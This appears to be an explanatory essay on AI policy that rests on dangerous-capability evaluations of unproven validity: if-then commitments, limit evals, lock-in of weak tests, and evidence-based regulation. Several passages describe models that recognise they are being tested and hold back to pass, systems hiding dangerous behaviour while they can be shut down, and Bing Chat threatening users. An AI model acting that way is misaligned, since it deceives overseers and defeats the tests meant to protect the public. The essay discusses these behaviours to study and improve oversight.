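# AI governance that depends on evaluation methods not yet shown to work

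## How AI policy came to depend on tests of dangerous capabilities

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into well-protected computer systems. Evaluators usually give the model a series of questions or tasks and score its responses. Some studies also measure how well people do with the model's help. The leading AI companies began tying duties to these tests in 2023, and a growing number of governments have since done the same.

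The usual device is the if-then commitment, a promise or rule of the form "if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, with a delay if necessary". The level of capability that triggers the commitment is called the capability threshold, or by some writers a tripwire. Part of the attraction is that people who disagree about when dangerous models will arrive, or whether they ever will, can sign the same commitment, since a sceptic expects to pay for little beyond the testing. But the commitment depends on tests to determine which side of the threshold a model is on, and nobody has yet shown that the tests do this reliably.

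### One commitment from start to finish

Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea in 2023, worked through a full example in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. The danger in his example is that an AI model could take the place of an expert adviser. Few people know how to produce a given chemical or biological weapon, and very few of those would want to. A model that could coach a beginner by looking at pictures of the work and pointing out what went wrong would make that expertise available to anyone who could use the model.

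Karnofsky set the threshold at the ability to advise a malicious person so well that the person has a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. In his notes, he suggests that the person might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no deep experience in the field, and that a "substantial chance" might mean anything above 10 per cent. Company policies tend to be vaguer. The matching threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and deploy such weapons, and the company does not put a figure on "significantly".

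Once a model reaches the threshold, the developer must offer it only in ways that would reliably stop a determined user from getting the advice. The developer must also store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, where terrorists would be very unlikely to get them, because anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes the model refuse. A developer that cannot do both should not release the model or even keep it. In practice, that probably means pausing development when the first warning signs appear.

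To settle how much an AI model helps people make and release a particular weapon, a developer would have to recruit determined, reasonably talented people with no relevant expertise and tell them to do it. One group would get basic equipment, search engines, textbooks and the model, and a control group would get everything except the model. The difference between the groups' results would be the uplift, which is how much better people perform a task with the model than with other resources such as the internet. Nobody can run this experiment, because any participant who succeeded would have released a weapon.

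So evaluators use substitutes. The closest is a laboratory study in which novices attempt the hardest steps on something harmless, for instance a pathogen that does not spread between people but is about as hard to handle. Such studies are slow and expensive. Another design uses no AI. Some participants can chat with a human expert, who stands in for a future model, and others cannot. This does not measure any existing model, but evaluators learn where novices get stuck and when advice helps them most, and they can turn the transcripts into questions for real models. The cheapest substitute is a quick set of written questions about biology or chemistry. Simple tests like these were the most common kind when Karnofsky wrote.

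Each of these is a proxy test, a cheap and safe test that stands in for a capability too expensive or dangerous to test directly. Answering questions about biology is much easier than guiding a beginner through a weapons project, so a model that does badly on the questions is unlikely to be a good adviser, but a model that does well may or may not be. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) concluded that easy tests are reassuring while models are weak, but give neither reassurance nor a clear sign of danger once models improve. Karnofsky wanted developers to prepare "limit evals" as a backstop, meaning the hardest tests that anyone could in principle run within a year or so, whatever the expense. In one such test, the model would guide an amateur through every step of a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. He conceded that even a model that passed might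 pose no real danger outside the laboratory, but the developer would have no practical way left to find out, and he thought it should act as if the danger were present.

Scores can also mislead for reasons unrelated to the choice of test. A model may do worse than it could because the testers prompted it clumsily or gave it no tools. Evaluators therefore try to draw out a model's best performance through prompting, tools or further training, a process called elicitation, but they do not always do enough. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its own policy and found that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step, though it judged the risk of a substantial underestimate to be low. Scores can instead be too high when a model has seen similar problems in training and repeats a memorised solution that it could not have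 worked out.

Because the tests are rough and easier than the real task, a careful developer leaves a safety buffer by introducing safeguards when the tests suggest that the model is near the threshold, without waiting for proof that it has crossed it. To choose the size of the buffer, the developer has to forecast how fast the capability will grow. Anthropic's first policy called for a buffer of six-fold further scaling. In the same 2024 review, the company acknowledged that it had not designed its evaluations in one domain to establish that buffer, and that its techniques could not give confident predictions of this kind.

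The safeguards also need to be tested. A developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, use a second AI system to watch for them, or try to remove the dangerous knowledge from the model. A "red team" then tries to get past these safeguards and extract dangerous advice, and the safeguards count as sufficient only if the team fails.

In May 2025, Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 under a stricter set of safeguards called ASL-3. These included filters that check requests and answers for weapons-related content, and more than 100 security controls around the model's weights. The company had not determined that the model was over the threshold for these safeguards. Its policy also required them for models that it could not show to be sufficiently far below the threshold. No test had shown that the model gave uplift to people with basic scientific training, but Anthropic later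 explained that improving scores meant it could no longer confidently rule this out.

### From company policies to law

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with broadly similar documents. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. OpenAI graded its models from "low" to "critical" in four categories of risk, and promised to deploy only those that scored "medium" or below with safeguards in place. Google DeepMind also defined thresholds, but at first left itself free to choose the safeguards for each one case by case.

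Governments took up the idea almost at once. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies, including Amazon, Meta, Samsung and China's Zhipu, had agreed to the same voluntary commitments. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archive copy of the text, the companies undertook to define thresholds of intolerable risk, to assess whether their models had breached them, and in the extreme not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not reduce. The commitments depend on companies being able to make that assessment, but the text prescribes no particular test and states only that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". The UK government reported that ministers at the summit also agreed to develop shared risk thresholds of their own. One candidate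 was a model helping someone acquire chemical or biological weapons.

Laws came next. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) lists three sets of rules that have started to require developers to create and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. In his primer, Karnofsky had imagined a slower sequence of voluntary commitments, then formal standards and outside audits, then regulation once the practices had proved workable, perhaps two years on. In 2024 he thought it was too early for policymakers to prescribe specific commitments.

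People who built the tests had already warned against relying on them. In March 2024, two months before Seoul, Time profiled METR, a nonprofit that had tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic. Lawmakers and executives were converging on a plan to test AI models for danger. Time reported that METR's founder, Beth Barnes, and many other safety researchers feared that this plan might be "betting the house on safety tests that don't yet exist". METR's policy director, Chris Painter, said, "The evals are not ready." He doubted that they would be good enough within a year, and AI development would continue in the meantime. Officials at the US standards agency NIST and a researcher on OpenAI's own testing team also admitted, in milder terms, that they did not have a settled method.

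At the time, METR gave a model every advantage, in prompts, tools and extra training, and tested whether it still failed. As long as models failed badly, METR could be fairly confident that they were safe to release. Barnes expected that confidence to shrink as models improved. The later history of the biological tests supports her prediction, at least at Anthropic, which conceded in its 2026 revision that the science could not yet provide "dispositive answers".

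### Four degrees of dependence

Policies lean on these tests to very different extents, and an objection to one arrangement may have no force against another.

AI policy depends most on tests when a result triggers a duty. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that in September 2026, after further evaluations, the company concluded that its model Astra met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI judged that, with the right tools and access, the model could find previously unknown security flaws and turn them into working attacks on many well-defended systems without human direction. That finding obliged OpenAI to apply stronger safeguards before release. Such safeguards take computing power, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20 per cent.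 Under a rule like this, a test that misses a danger leaves the model without the safeguards it needs, while a false alarm causes needless expense, delay and refusals to people with legitimate questions.

A looser rule makes developers test their models but lets them choose how. The EU's AI Act requires companies that create particularly powerful models to evaluate them for safety, but the Act itself doesn't specify a test of biological or cyber capability. This freedom lets a developer meet the requirement with a poor test, sometimes without knowing the test is poor, and the regulator has to judge whether the method was good enough.

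California's SB 53 requires developers to publish their frameworks for assessing catastrophic risks, so outsiders can see how they test. Publication doesn't fix a bad method by itself, but it lets other researchers find the method's flaws. A legislature can also require publication without believing that any existing test works.

In the remaining arrangement, an outside auditor checks that the developer did what it promised. In September 2026, executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary document at the White House. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, they pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. An auditor can confirm that a company ran its tests honestly without knowing whether the tests detect dangerous capabilities. Outside evaluators also have little time.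 SecureBio, a nonprofit that examines the biological capabilities of models, disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days to evaluate Astra and that it received four. The standard SecureBio uses to report its working conditions suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty.

Most real policies mix these arrangements, and the pressure at the end of 2026 is towards the most demanding of them. On 30 November, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, set out principles for American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) lists his proposals, which include safety thresholds that companies must meet before advancing their models further, and independent testing backed by government power to block a model. OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the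 future* the same day. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reported that OpenAI wants developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they build more powerful systems. OpenAI would base common benchmarks partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts what comes next in a text, and partly on other tests. Perplexity is easy to measure precisely, but its relation to any particular danger is much less clear, so the proposal would still need other tests to make that connection.

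### What it would mean for a test to work

Testing specialists define validity as the degree to which a test result supports the conclusion drawn from it, here a conclusion about danger in the real world. Validity therefore depends on the conclusion as well as the test. For example, a low score on a set of biology questions can support the conclusion that a model is too weak to advise a weapon-maker, even if a high score on the same questions would not support the conclusion that it is strong enough to do so.

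Showing that a dangerous-capability evaluation works would require evidence of four things. The test must detect the capability when it is present and not report it when it is absent. Another competent team must get the same result when they repeat the test. The results must also predict what happens outside the test, when people use the model for their own purposes over weeks or months.

Repeatability is the easiest of these to check, because evaluators can use any model. It is also the least informative, because a test can give the same wrong result every time. Evaluators can check for false alarms on old, weak models that everyone agrees are harmless, but the errors that matter will occur with models close to the threshold, where people do not agree on which are harmless.

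It is hard to check whether evaluations can detect a dangerous capability. The makers of a new blood test try it on patients known to have the disease and on healthy people, and count the mistakes. AI evaluators cannot do the same, because there is no agreed example of a model that can take a novice all the way to a biological weapon, and so no way to see whether the question sets would flag one. Claude Opus 4 cannot serve as the example, because Anthropic never determined that it had the capability. Astra looks more promising, but OpenAI assigned it the "Critical" label largely on the strength of evaluations, and checking evaluations against a label that other evaluations produced is close to circular. An actual attack would settle the matter, but the whole system exists to prevent one.

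The experiments in which a human expert advises novices by chat are a partial substitute, because they can test the theory of the danger. If novices fail even with a real specialist advising them, an AI adviser of the same quality is less of a threat than the policies assume. If they succeed, evaluators learn what kind of help a dangerous model would have to give, but not whether an inexpensive question set would identify a model able to give it.

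Predicting how a model will behave outside a test is no easier. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is "very difficult" to ensure that results reveal much beyond the settings of the test. Models also increasingly show evaluation awareness, meaning that they recognize they are being tested, and this may change how they behave. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models in contexts where the models believe nobody is watching. A model that holds back during a test could pass an evaluation it would otherwise have failed, which would falsely reassure people that it is safe.

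A government that insisted on full proof that these tests work before using them might therefore have to wait until a dangerous model existed. One that uses them without that proof is counting on them to improve once policy depends on them. Requiring the tests could speed their development by bringing in the money, expertise and access to models that better tests need. It could also preserve weak tests by giving companies and regulators a reason to keep the ones that companies already know how to pass.

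## The case for adopting early and revising

Holden Karnofsky has made the fullest case for using immature tests now. *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024), a December 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, contains the core of the argument. AI companies release rough products and improve them in use, and Karnofsky wants them to manage the risks of AI in the same way.

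He disclosed in the December papers that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest, through her, in both Anthropic and OpenAI. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, his personal post from February 2026, he began advising Anthropic on its policy about a year after the company adopted it, which would be around the time of the Carnegie papers. He joined the company in January 2025, and Mathews and Goldman (2025), in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband*, reported that he was working on the same policy.

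It is convenient for companies to write their own rules and revise them as they go. But Karnofsky also wrote that developers should eventually face stricter regulation than they would choose for themselves. His interests matter most where the argument rests on his judgement of what companies would otherwise do, because readers cannot easily check that judgement.

### Why Karnofsky would not wait

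Other industries took decades to learn how to manage their risks, and they had easier problems. The US nuclear regulator quantifies a power plant's risks, but only for events that could damage the reactor core and release radioactivity. The Food and Drug Administration generally asks for studies of a drug's effects on health indicators that the researchers chose beforehand. Concerns about AI are much broader and vaguer, ranging from invasions of privacy to systems that act against human control.

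To manage just one risk, that AI helps people make chemical or biological weapons, a developer would want to know which steps of the work a model makes easier, for which weapons, for what kinds of people, and by how much. There are no past cases of such attacks to study, no statistics on how often they happen, and no established safety programme to copy. Karnofsky thought that solid answers might not be available until a clearly dangerous model existed, and that mature practice "could take decades".

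AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* is more hopeful about borrowing existing methods. It suggests giving each kind of risk an owner and having the owners meet regularly as a committee. It also suggests borrowing from FAIR, a cybersecurity framework that makes risk easier to measure by separating the quality of the attacker from the quality of the defences. Developers could adopt both fairly quickly, but this would speed up good organisation more than good measurement. A company using FAIR would still have to estimate how much its model strengthens an attacker, which the tests cannot yet measure.

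Meanwhile, companies keep releasing models. Two opposing camps argue for delay because the science is immature. One would hold back AI development until risk management can give high assurance, and the other would hold back regulation while development continues without restrictions. Karnofsky argued that both positions look less attractive and less realistic if the wait is likely to last decades.

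Karnofsky concluded that the practical choice in 2024 was between rough commitments and almost nothing. He largely agreed with critics that the company policies were vague and lacked features that are normal in older industries, but he didn't think anyone was about to offer rigorous commitments in their place. Without the rough commitments, he expected companies to put off managing the risks of AI until they understood them much better.

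This premise is a forecast, and he gave little evidence for it. It also applies only to safeguards that are expensive or need long preparation, such as protecting a model's weights from a foreign intelligence service. Karnofsky explained in his paper on thresholds that cheap, quick safeguards don't need an if-then commitment, because a developer can introduce them as soon as a risk seems even somewhat plausible. For those safeguards, developers don't have to choose between a rough commitment and nothing.

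### What a commitment adds to research

Researchers can study dangerous-capability evaluations without attaching any policy to them, but Karnofsky argued in the Carnegie Endowment primer that a commitment helps by giving them a definite question to answer, namely whether a model is close to the threshold. A team could then build slow, expensive tests to answer it clearly and cheaper ones to try to approximate that answer.

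METR, which worked with Karnofsky on the original idea, provides some support for this. Painter (2025), in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, reported that companies drafting such policies often ask METR which tests can stand in for each threshold, and whether those tests measure an increase in risk over what people could already do with a Google search. A company with no threshold to meet has much less reason to ask these questions.

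Painter had also seen these policies lead companies to hire more people for safety and security. Executives tend to see the team that builds new models as the source of their products, and the safety team as nice to have. Once a policy links capabilities to safeguards, executives can see that unfinished safeguards might delay the next model. METR advises companies on these policies, so Painter has a stake in their success, but the work also puts him in a good position to see how companies respond. Anthropic similarly said that several of its teams had to expand their hiring greatly to be ready for ASL-3 in time.

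Painter agreed with Karnofsky that people who think the dangers are remote give up little by accepting such a commitment, but that is true only if the tests are accurate. A sceptic who had accepted Anthropic's policy would have paid for the stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4, although the company never found that the model had crossed the threshold. The burden can be severe for a small company. One person told Painter that meeting the proposed security requirements might mean halting the work of a 30-person team and moving everyone onto security. People who fear that the danger is close also depend on the tests, since the commitment does not protect them if an evaluation misses a dangerous capability.

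### Early release and iteration

Karnofsky saw the early safety policies as similar to the "minimum viable product" that software companies often release first, a basic version that customers can use while the company finds out what is wrong with it. A company sets a provisional threshold, runs the tests it has, notices where they fail or confuse people, and publishes a better version of the policy. He thought this could be the fastest way to gather the data that rigorous research needs.

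The companies presented their first policies as drafts. OpenAI marked its framework "Beta" and called its estimates of the risk levels "speculative". Google DeepMind described its own as exploratory and listed improvements it hoped to make. Anthropic called its commitments a "current best guess". In his paper on thresholds, Karnofsky defended this approach, which he compared to "building the airplane while flying it". Companies that waited to research every part of a policy thoroughly could be waiting for years, while the capabilities they were worried about kept growing.

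He conceded that policies made this way would often lack explanation and justification. He asked critics to look instead at how often a company revises its policy, and whether it lists its main unanswered questions and eventually answers them. He was already dissatisfied in December 2024 that companies had published few revisions and that many had no policy.

Anthropic took 13 months to replace its first policy but has since revised it often, reaching version 3.4 by July 2026. OpenAI was slower at first. When MIRI, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, reviewed five company frameworks in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, it examined Anthropic's policy from March 2025 and an OpenAI framework from December 2023.

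But frequent revisions don't necessarily improve a framework. A count of revisions would include version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped the company's implied promise to pause development unilaterally, whether or not that change improved safety. MIRI proposed judging frameworks instead by how well they manage threats that are already understood, how much they improve understanding of other threats, and whether they allow for threats that nobody yet understands. A company could do badly on all three criteria even if it revised its framework every month.

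Karnofsky's other criterion, whether companies resolve their open questions, is more useful and harder to meet. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to answer questions left open by its tests of Claude Opus 4, but in February 2026 it still described the results as ambiguous.

### Lighter rules for governments

A company can publish a new policy at any time, but a legislature has to fight a political battle over every amendment, perhaps after the balance of power has shifted. Giving the job to an agency is also hard to reverse, because it gives people powers that may take another battle to remove. For these reasons, Karnofsky did not want governments to copy the companies' commitments into law, and he suggested three lighter ways to act.

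A law could push or require companies to develop and publish risk management practices with certain broad features, such as a third-party audit, and leave the details to the companies. California's SB 53 is close to this model. If a test turns out to be poor, the company can replace it without waiting for the legislature, although it can also keep the poor test.

Governments could also create institutes with the money to hire qualified people but limited powers. Such an institute might publish reports and advice that nobody has to follow. Politicians could strengthen or weaken it later, depending partly on how much credibility it had earned. Both an institute and a duty to publish would generate evidence for later rules, which is the aim of what some scholars call evidence-seeking policy.

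The remaining suggestion is to pass a law that gives courts general guidance on lawsuits over harm that AI has caused or is about to cause, and to let judges decide each case on its details. A court could consider the best tests available at the time, whereas a detailed statute might tie the court to the tests that existed when legislators wrote it. But courts usually act late, and a lawsuit would do little to remedy harm as severe as a pandemic.

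None of these laws would make a test result trigger a legal duty. The mandatory safety thresholds that Amodei proposed in November 2026 therefore go well beyond what Karnofsky defended in 2024. Anyone who uses Karnofsky's argument to support those thresholds has to show that the tests have matured since 2024.

Karnofsky himself was unsure that if-then commitments would mature in time. In the Carnegie Endowment primer, he described work on them as "experimenting and prototyping" and warned that many of the tests of 2024 might look misguided after another year or two. He thought the commitments might not be good enough to contain extremely dangerous capabilities if these arrived within a few years. He also did not expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing towards large profits. He suggested that early commitments include an escape clause letting a company stop complying if a rival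 outside the system was close to building a more capable model.

### Limit evals

Karnofsky wanted every threshold to come with a limit eval, the hardest test that anyone could in principle run. It would serve as a backstop, and describing it in advance would also make the intended level of capability much clearer. Company policies at the time used phrases such as "meaningfully improved assistance", which testers can read in several ways. This vagueness did little harm while models failed easy tests, because they fell short of the threshold on almost any reading. Once models pass the easy tests, somebody has to decide what the phrase means, and by then a company may have a finished model that it wants to sell.

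Designers can also use the limit eval to decide what their cheaper tests should measure. If every model that can pass the limit eval can also pass a certain set of questions, then a model that fails the questions would fail the limit eval too, and nobody needs to run the limit eval on it. This works only if the questions test something the limit eval requires and the testers have drawn out the model's best performance.

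Karnofsky sketched limit evals for several kinds of danger:

- For cyberattacks, people with the skills of a mid-level state hacking programme would use the model to attempt attacks as difficult as those of the top intelligence services. Their targets would be organisations that had agreed to take part, and the attackers would report how they got in without taking sensitive data.
- For political persuasion, a professional would design a campaign around the AI. Researchers would randomly assign volunteers to the AI campaign or to traditional methods, and compare the cost of each changed vote.
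- For advanced weapons, people with some expertise would use the model to attempt safe tasks that normally require the best specialists. Karnofsky pointed to a precedent, the Nth Country Experiment, in which an American weapons laboratory asked physicists fresh from their doctorates to design a nuclear bomb without access to classified information.
- For research on AI itself, the model would attempt the work of human researchers. Some of that work takes months to show results, so he also suggested watching for a sudden acceleration in the performance of new models.

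Luca Righetti, whom Karnofsky thanks in these papers, had made a similar proposal in *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* (2024). He would compare a group that has the AI with a group that does not, perhaps giving them three months and paying a lot of money to anyone who succeeds. The second group matters because if both groups often succeeded, the AI would not be the cause. That result would still be alarming, but putting safeguards on models would probably do little to lower the risk.

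The main practical problem with limit evals is that they struggle to keep up with models. Anthropic found that by the time a laboratory study finishes, more powerful models are available. Even difficult tests can soon become too easy. METR tried to write AI research tasks that would take experts from top companies eight hours, and the models it tested did about as well as the humans had done after two hours. Painter expected that models might soon master tasks this difficult, and urged companies to prepare for when they could no longer argue that a model was safe because it was incapable.

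### When nobody notices that a test has failed

The weakest part of Karnofsky's argument is the premise that companies will learn from using the tests. Customers complain when an ordinary product fails, but a test that misses a dangerous capability gives the same result as it would for a harmless model. The developer may find out about the mistake only after someone has used the model to hurt people.

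Karnofsky himself had described a version of this problem in an earlier essay, *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, where he wished that AI safety research were more like car safety research. Engineers crash test cars, and drivers try new models where there is little traffic, so a faulty steering wheel will probably show up before it kills anyone. If it doesn't, there may be a handful of accidents and then a recall. He feared that AI would not give such clear warnings, because a system might hide its dangerous behaviour or behave well only while people had the power to shut it down. The essay was about AI systems that develop harmful aims of their own, but tests of whether a model helps with weapons also lack a safe real-world trial, since nobody can release a model to see how many attacks follow.

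False alarms are easier to notice than missed dangers. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky describes how Anthropic's filters led to appeals for exemptions, and to customer complaints when they blocked harmless requests. Customers don't complain that a filter or a test was too lenient. A company that revises its policy in response to feedback will therefore tend to correct too much caution faster than too little, and its safeguards could become weaker over many revisions.

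The best reply begins with the flaws that companies can find without anyone getting hurt. In its 2024 review, Anthropic found that its elicitation had been poor. By 2026 it had also learned that its models passed most of the quick tests and that its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Researchers might have discovered the first of these flaws on their own, but the ambiguity became hard to ignore when the company had to decide whether a real model had crossed a threshold.

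Missed dangers are harder to find, but evaluators can produce some of the feedback that real-world use does not provide. A limit eval is useful even if it finishes too late to affect the model's release. If a model did badly on the question sets but guided novices through a safe laboratory task of the right difficulty, evaluators would know that the questions had underestimated it and could correct them before testing the next model.

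Researchers can also build AI systems to test evaluation methods on. In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, Karnofsky called for "better model organisms", meaning AI systems that show early versions of a dangerous behaviour, such as deceiving their supervisors, while the risk is still low. For example, a team could train a model to hide a harmless skill and see whether evaluators who don't know about it can find it.

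Outside experts could catch other mistakes. Painter argued that dangerous-capability evaluations need much more peer review, and cited Righetti's examination of OpenAI's biological tests as an example. Without such review, companies may publish long reports that nobody reads closely enough to judge whether the tests are good proxies for the thresholds.

These methods make the premise more plausible, but a company does not get their benefits just by adopting a policy and running its usual tests. Someone has to pay for the slow trials, build the deceptive models and give outsiders enough information to find mistakes. Karnofsky later wrote that he had overestimated how well capability evaluations would inform the world about the risks.

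Waiting would not produce the missing feedback either. Without any policy, researchers would have no more attacks to learn from, and they would probably have less money and less access to the newest models. One advantage of waiting is that a company cannot reassure people with the result of a test it has not run. How much this matters depends on what happens when a model passes. If the developer only has to publish its methods and keep testing, a missed danger may leave the public little worse off than having no test. But if a pass leads the developer to release a dangerous model it would otherwise have held back, the public is worse off because of the test.

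## The case for keeping unproven tests out of binding rules

Some people conclude that governments should keep dangerous-capability evaluations out of binding rules until someone shows that they work, because a mistaken pass can leave the public worse off than no test at all. They disagree about what to do in the meantime. Some would wait for the science to mature, some would require developers to disclose their methods now and leave thresholds for later, and others would regulate large AI developers as companies, regardless of how their models score.

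### Waiting for the science

The clearest argument for waiting came in response to SB 1047, a California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to test them for the ability to cause "critical harms", such as mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage, and to take reasonable care to prevent those harms. In August 2024 Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, asked Wiener to set it aside. Her letter described the science of AI safety as "still in its infancy" (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). No standardised evaluation could show with confidence that a model could cause a critical harm, yet the bill based legal liability on guidance that assumed such evaluations existed.

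The software industry group SIIA (2024) had made a similar complaint in May. It said companies could not tell what the bill meant by a "reasonable margin for safety", and it wanted legislators to let the standards agency NIST finish its work before considering any safety protocols. On this view, the harms of an early rule are more certain than the benefits. A test that doesn't work would protect nobody, and Lofgren expected developers to stop releasing open models that small companies rely on.

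Wiener (2024) replied four days later in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, pointing out that NIST had already published a detailed draft and that the largest developers had promised in Seoul to do this kind of testing. His bill referred to NIST's standards and to industry practice, so its requirements could change as those changed. If legislators insisted on complete clarity, he wrote, "the result will be to never enact any legislation at all". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

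Lofgren and Wiener were arguing about a real dilemma. Naming a test in a law may keep it in use after a better one exists, but without a named test, companies are unsure what they have to do. A later California Assembly analysis quoted the International AI Safety Report on the wider problem that early measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared.

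Wiener's fear of waiting forever has some support. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations cannot establish an upper limit on a model's capabilities within the current paradigm. If that is right, no amount of waiting will produce a test whose low score proves a model safe. In August 2026, two years after Lofgren's letter, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still called evaluation "an emerging science and immature field". Lofgren asked only for further study, but anyone who wants to wait should also specify what evidence would end the wait, such as a successful trial of a test on models with deliberately hidden skills.

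### How a rule could preserve a weak test

Waiting is more attractive if a bad rule would be hard to undo. Suppose a legislature lets developers release a model without extra safeguards if it scores below a certain mark on a set of biology questions written into law. Researchers then discover that some low-scoring models are very good at helping novices in the laboratory. Several pressures could still keep the old questions in place.

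If a law requires a specific test, replacing that test means changing the law. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) warned that evaluation methods go out of date "within months". Transformer, a publication on AI policy, considered a case in which new legislation took 24 months. Developers could release several generations of models in that time, all of them subject to the outdated test.

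Companies would also have spent money complying. A developer might have built software that runs the questions before every release, and its lawyers might have chosen a standard way to report the results. Auditors would have trained their staff to check those reports. A better test, perhaps a three-month laboratory trial with novices, would make much of this work useless and delay every release. Companies that had worked hardest to comply with the old rule could lose the most if it were replaced.

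Developers would meanwhile get better at passing the tests. They usually want high scores on AI tests, but here they would want low ones. A developer could remove the papers that answer the test questions from the training data and still have a model that can look at a photograph of a failed experiment and explain the mistake. It could also put little effort into drawing out the model's full abilities during testing. This wouldn't require bad faith, since a team under pressure to score below the threshold will keep trying changes until something works. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) recommended keeping evaluation materials secure and maintaining them over time to make gaming harder. But outside researchers can't easily criticise secret questions, so a weak test may stay in use longer.

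Regulators might hesitate to admit that an approved test was poor, because they would also be admitting that models already in use might be dangerous. Legislators would ask why the agency had cleared those models, and companies that had relied on the approval might sue. Asking for more evidence would be easier, particularly if no attack had happened yet.

Requiring an unproven test would also misdirect money. Developers would have to pay to run the test on each new model, but nobody would have to pay for research on a replacement. The biologists who could design one might spend their time administering the old test instead, because they would be paid for that work.

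A test can become dominant without a law that names it. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025), an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions, found that a single benchmark, BBQ, made up 96.4 per cent of all bias evaluation. Habit and convenience can evidently concentrate testing on one method, so keeping a test out of legislation does not guarantee that researchers will replace it.

Lock-in is a strong argument against writing a named test and a pass mark into law, but a weaker one against a general duty to test. The EU's AI Act requires evaluations to use standardised protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", so a better test can replace an old one without a vote. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) explains that lawmakers have avoided specifying what counts as a sufficient evaluation because such rules would be fragile and soon obsolete. Other pressures towards lock-in remain, because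 somebody still has to decide what the state of the art is, and companies and auditors will probably favour the test they already run.

### A blueprint for policy

In September 2024, seventeen academics argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024) that governments should have strong evidence of a risk before they adopt "highly committal" policy to address it. As a middle course between immediate rules and simple delay, they proposed that researchers and policymakers agree in the meantime on a blueprint that links conditions to possible policy responses. A condition could be a specific capability in a model or a harm that AI had demonstrably caused.

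They set out four milestones. Researchers would classify the risks, then study how much AI adds to each compared with existing technology such as search engines. They would also classify the available policies, and finally match policies to conditions.

Transformer noted that this closely resembles an if-then commitment. Both appeal to people who disagree about the risks, and both need regular evaluations to show when a condition has been met. If the condition is a harm, investigators can look for it, but only after people have suffered. If the condition is a capability, somebody has to test for it. Bommasani and colleagues accepted this and called for laboratory evaluations of dangerous capabilities as part of an early-warning system, alongside monitoring after release.

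The blueprint is therefore still vulnerable to weak tests. A high standard of evidence might even make the problem worse, because a rough test can more easily justify a minor precaution than prove that a condition has been met. If the laboratory tests miss a capability, the government will have no reason to use the response it has prepared.

### Rules that produce evidence

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that demanding too much evidence before regulating can stop anyone from gathering it. Companies hold much of the evidence and choose what to publish. Microsoft's Bing Chat assistant sometimes threatened users after its release in February 2023. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on their cause. An engineer's written warning can also help the other side in a lawsuit, so lawyers commonly advise companies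 against putting dangers in writing.

Even honest researchers will find more evidence of some risks than of others, because the effects of AI on society are hard to reproduce in a laboratory and there is no record of a disaster that has never happened before. Many researchers also depend on AI companies for money or jobs. Casper and colleagues criticised the seventeen academics because five of them had ties to for-profit companies that were not disclosed in their article. One of the five was Meta's vice-president of AI research. The article was later updated to note that several authors had other affiliations, but it still did not name them. The undisclosed ties are a good reason to read the proposal carefully, but they don't show that its argument is wrong.

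The reply rests on a distinction between substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their AI systems, and process rules, which limit how they do it. For food, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accepted that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate, though not necessarily decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules. But they thought it was a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing information.

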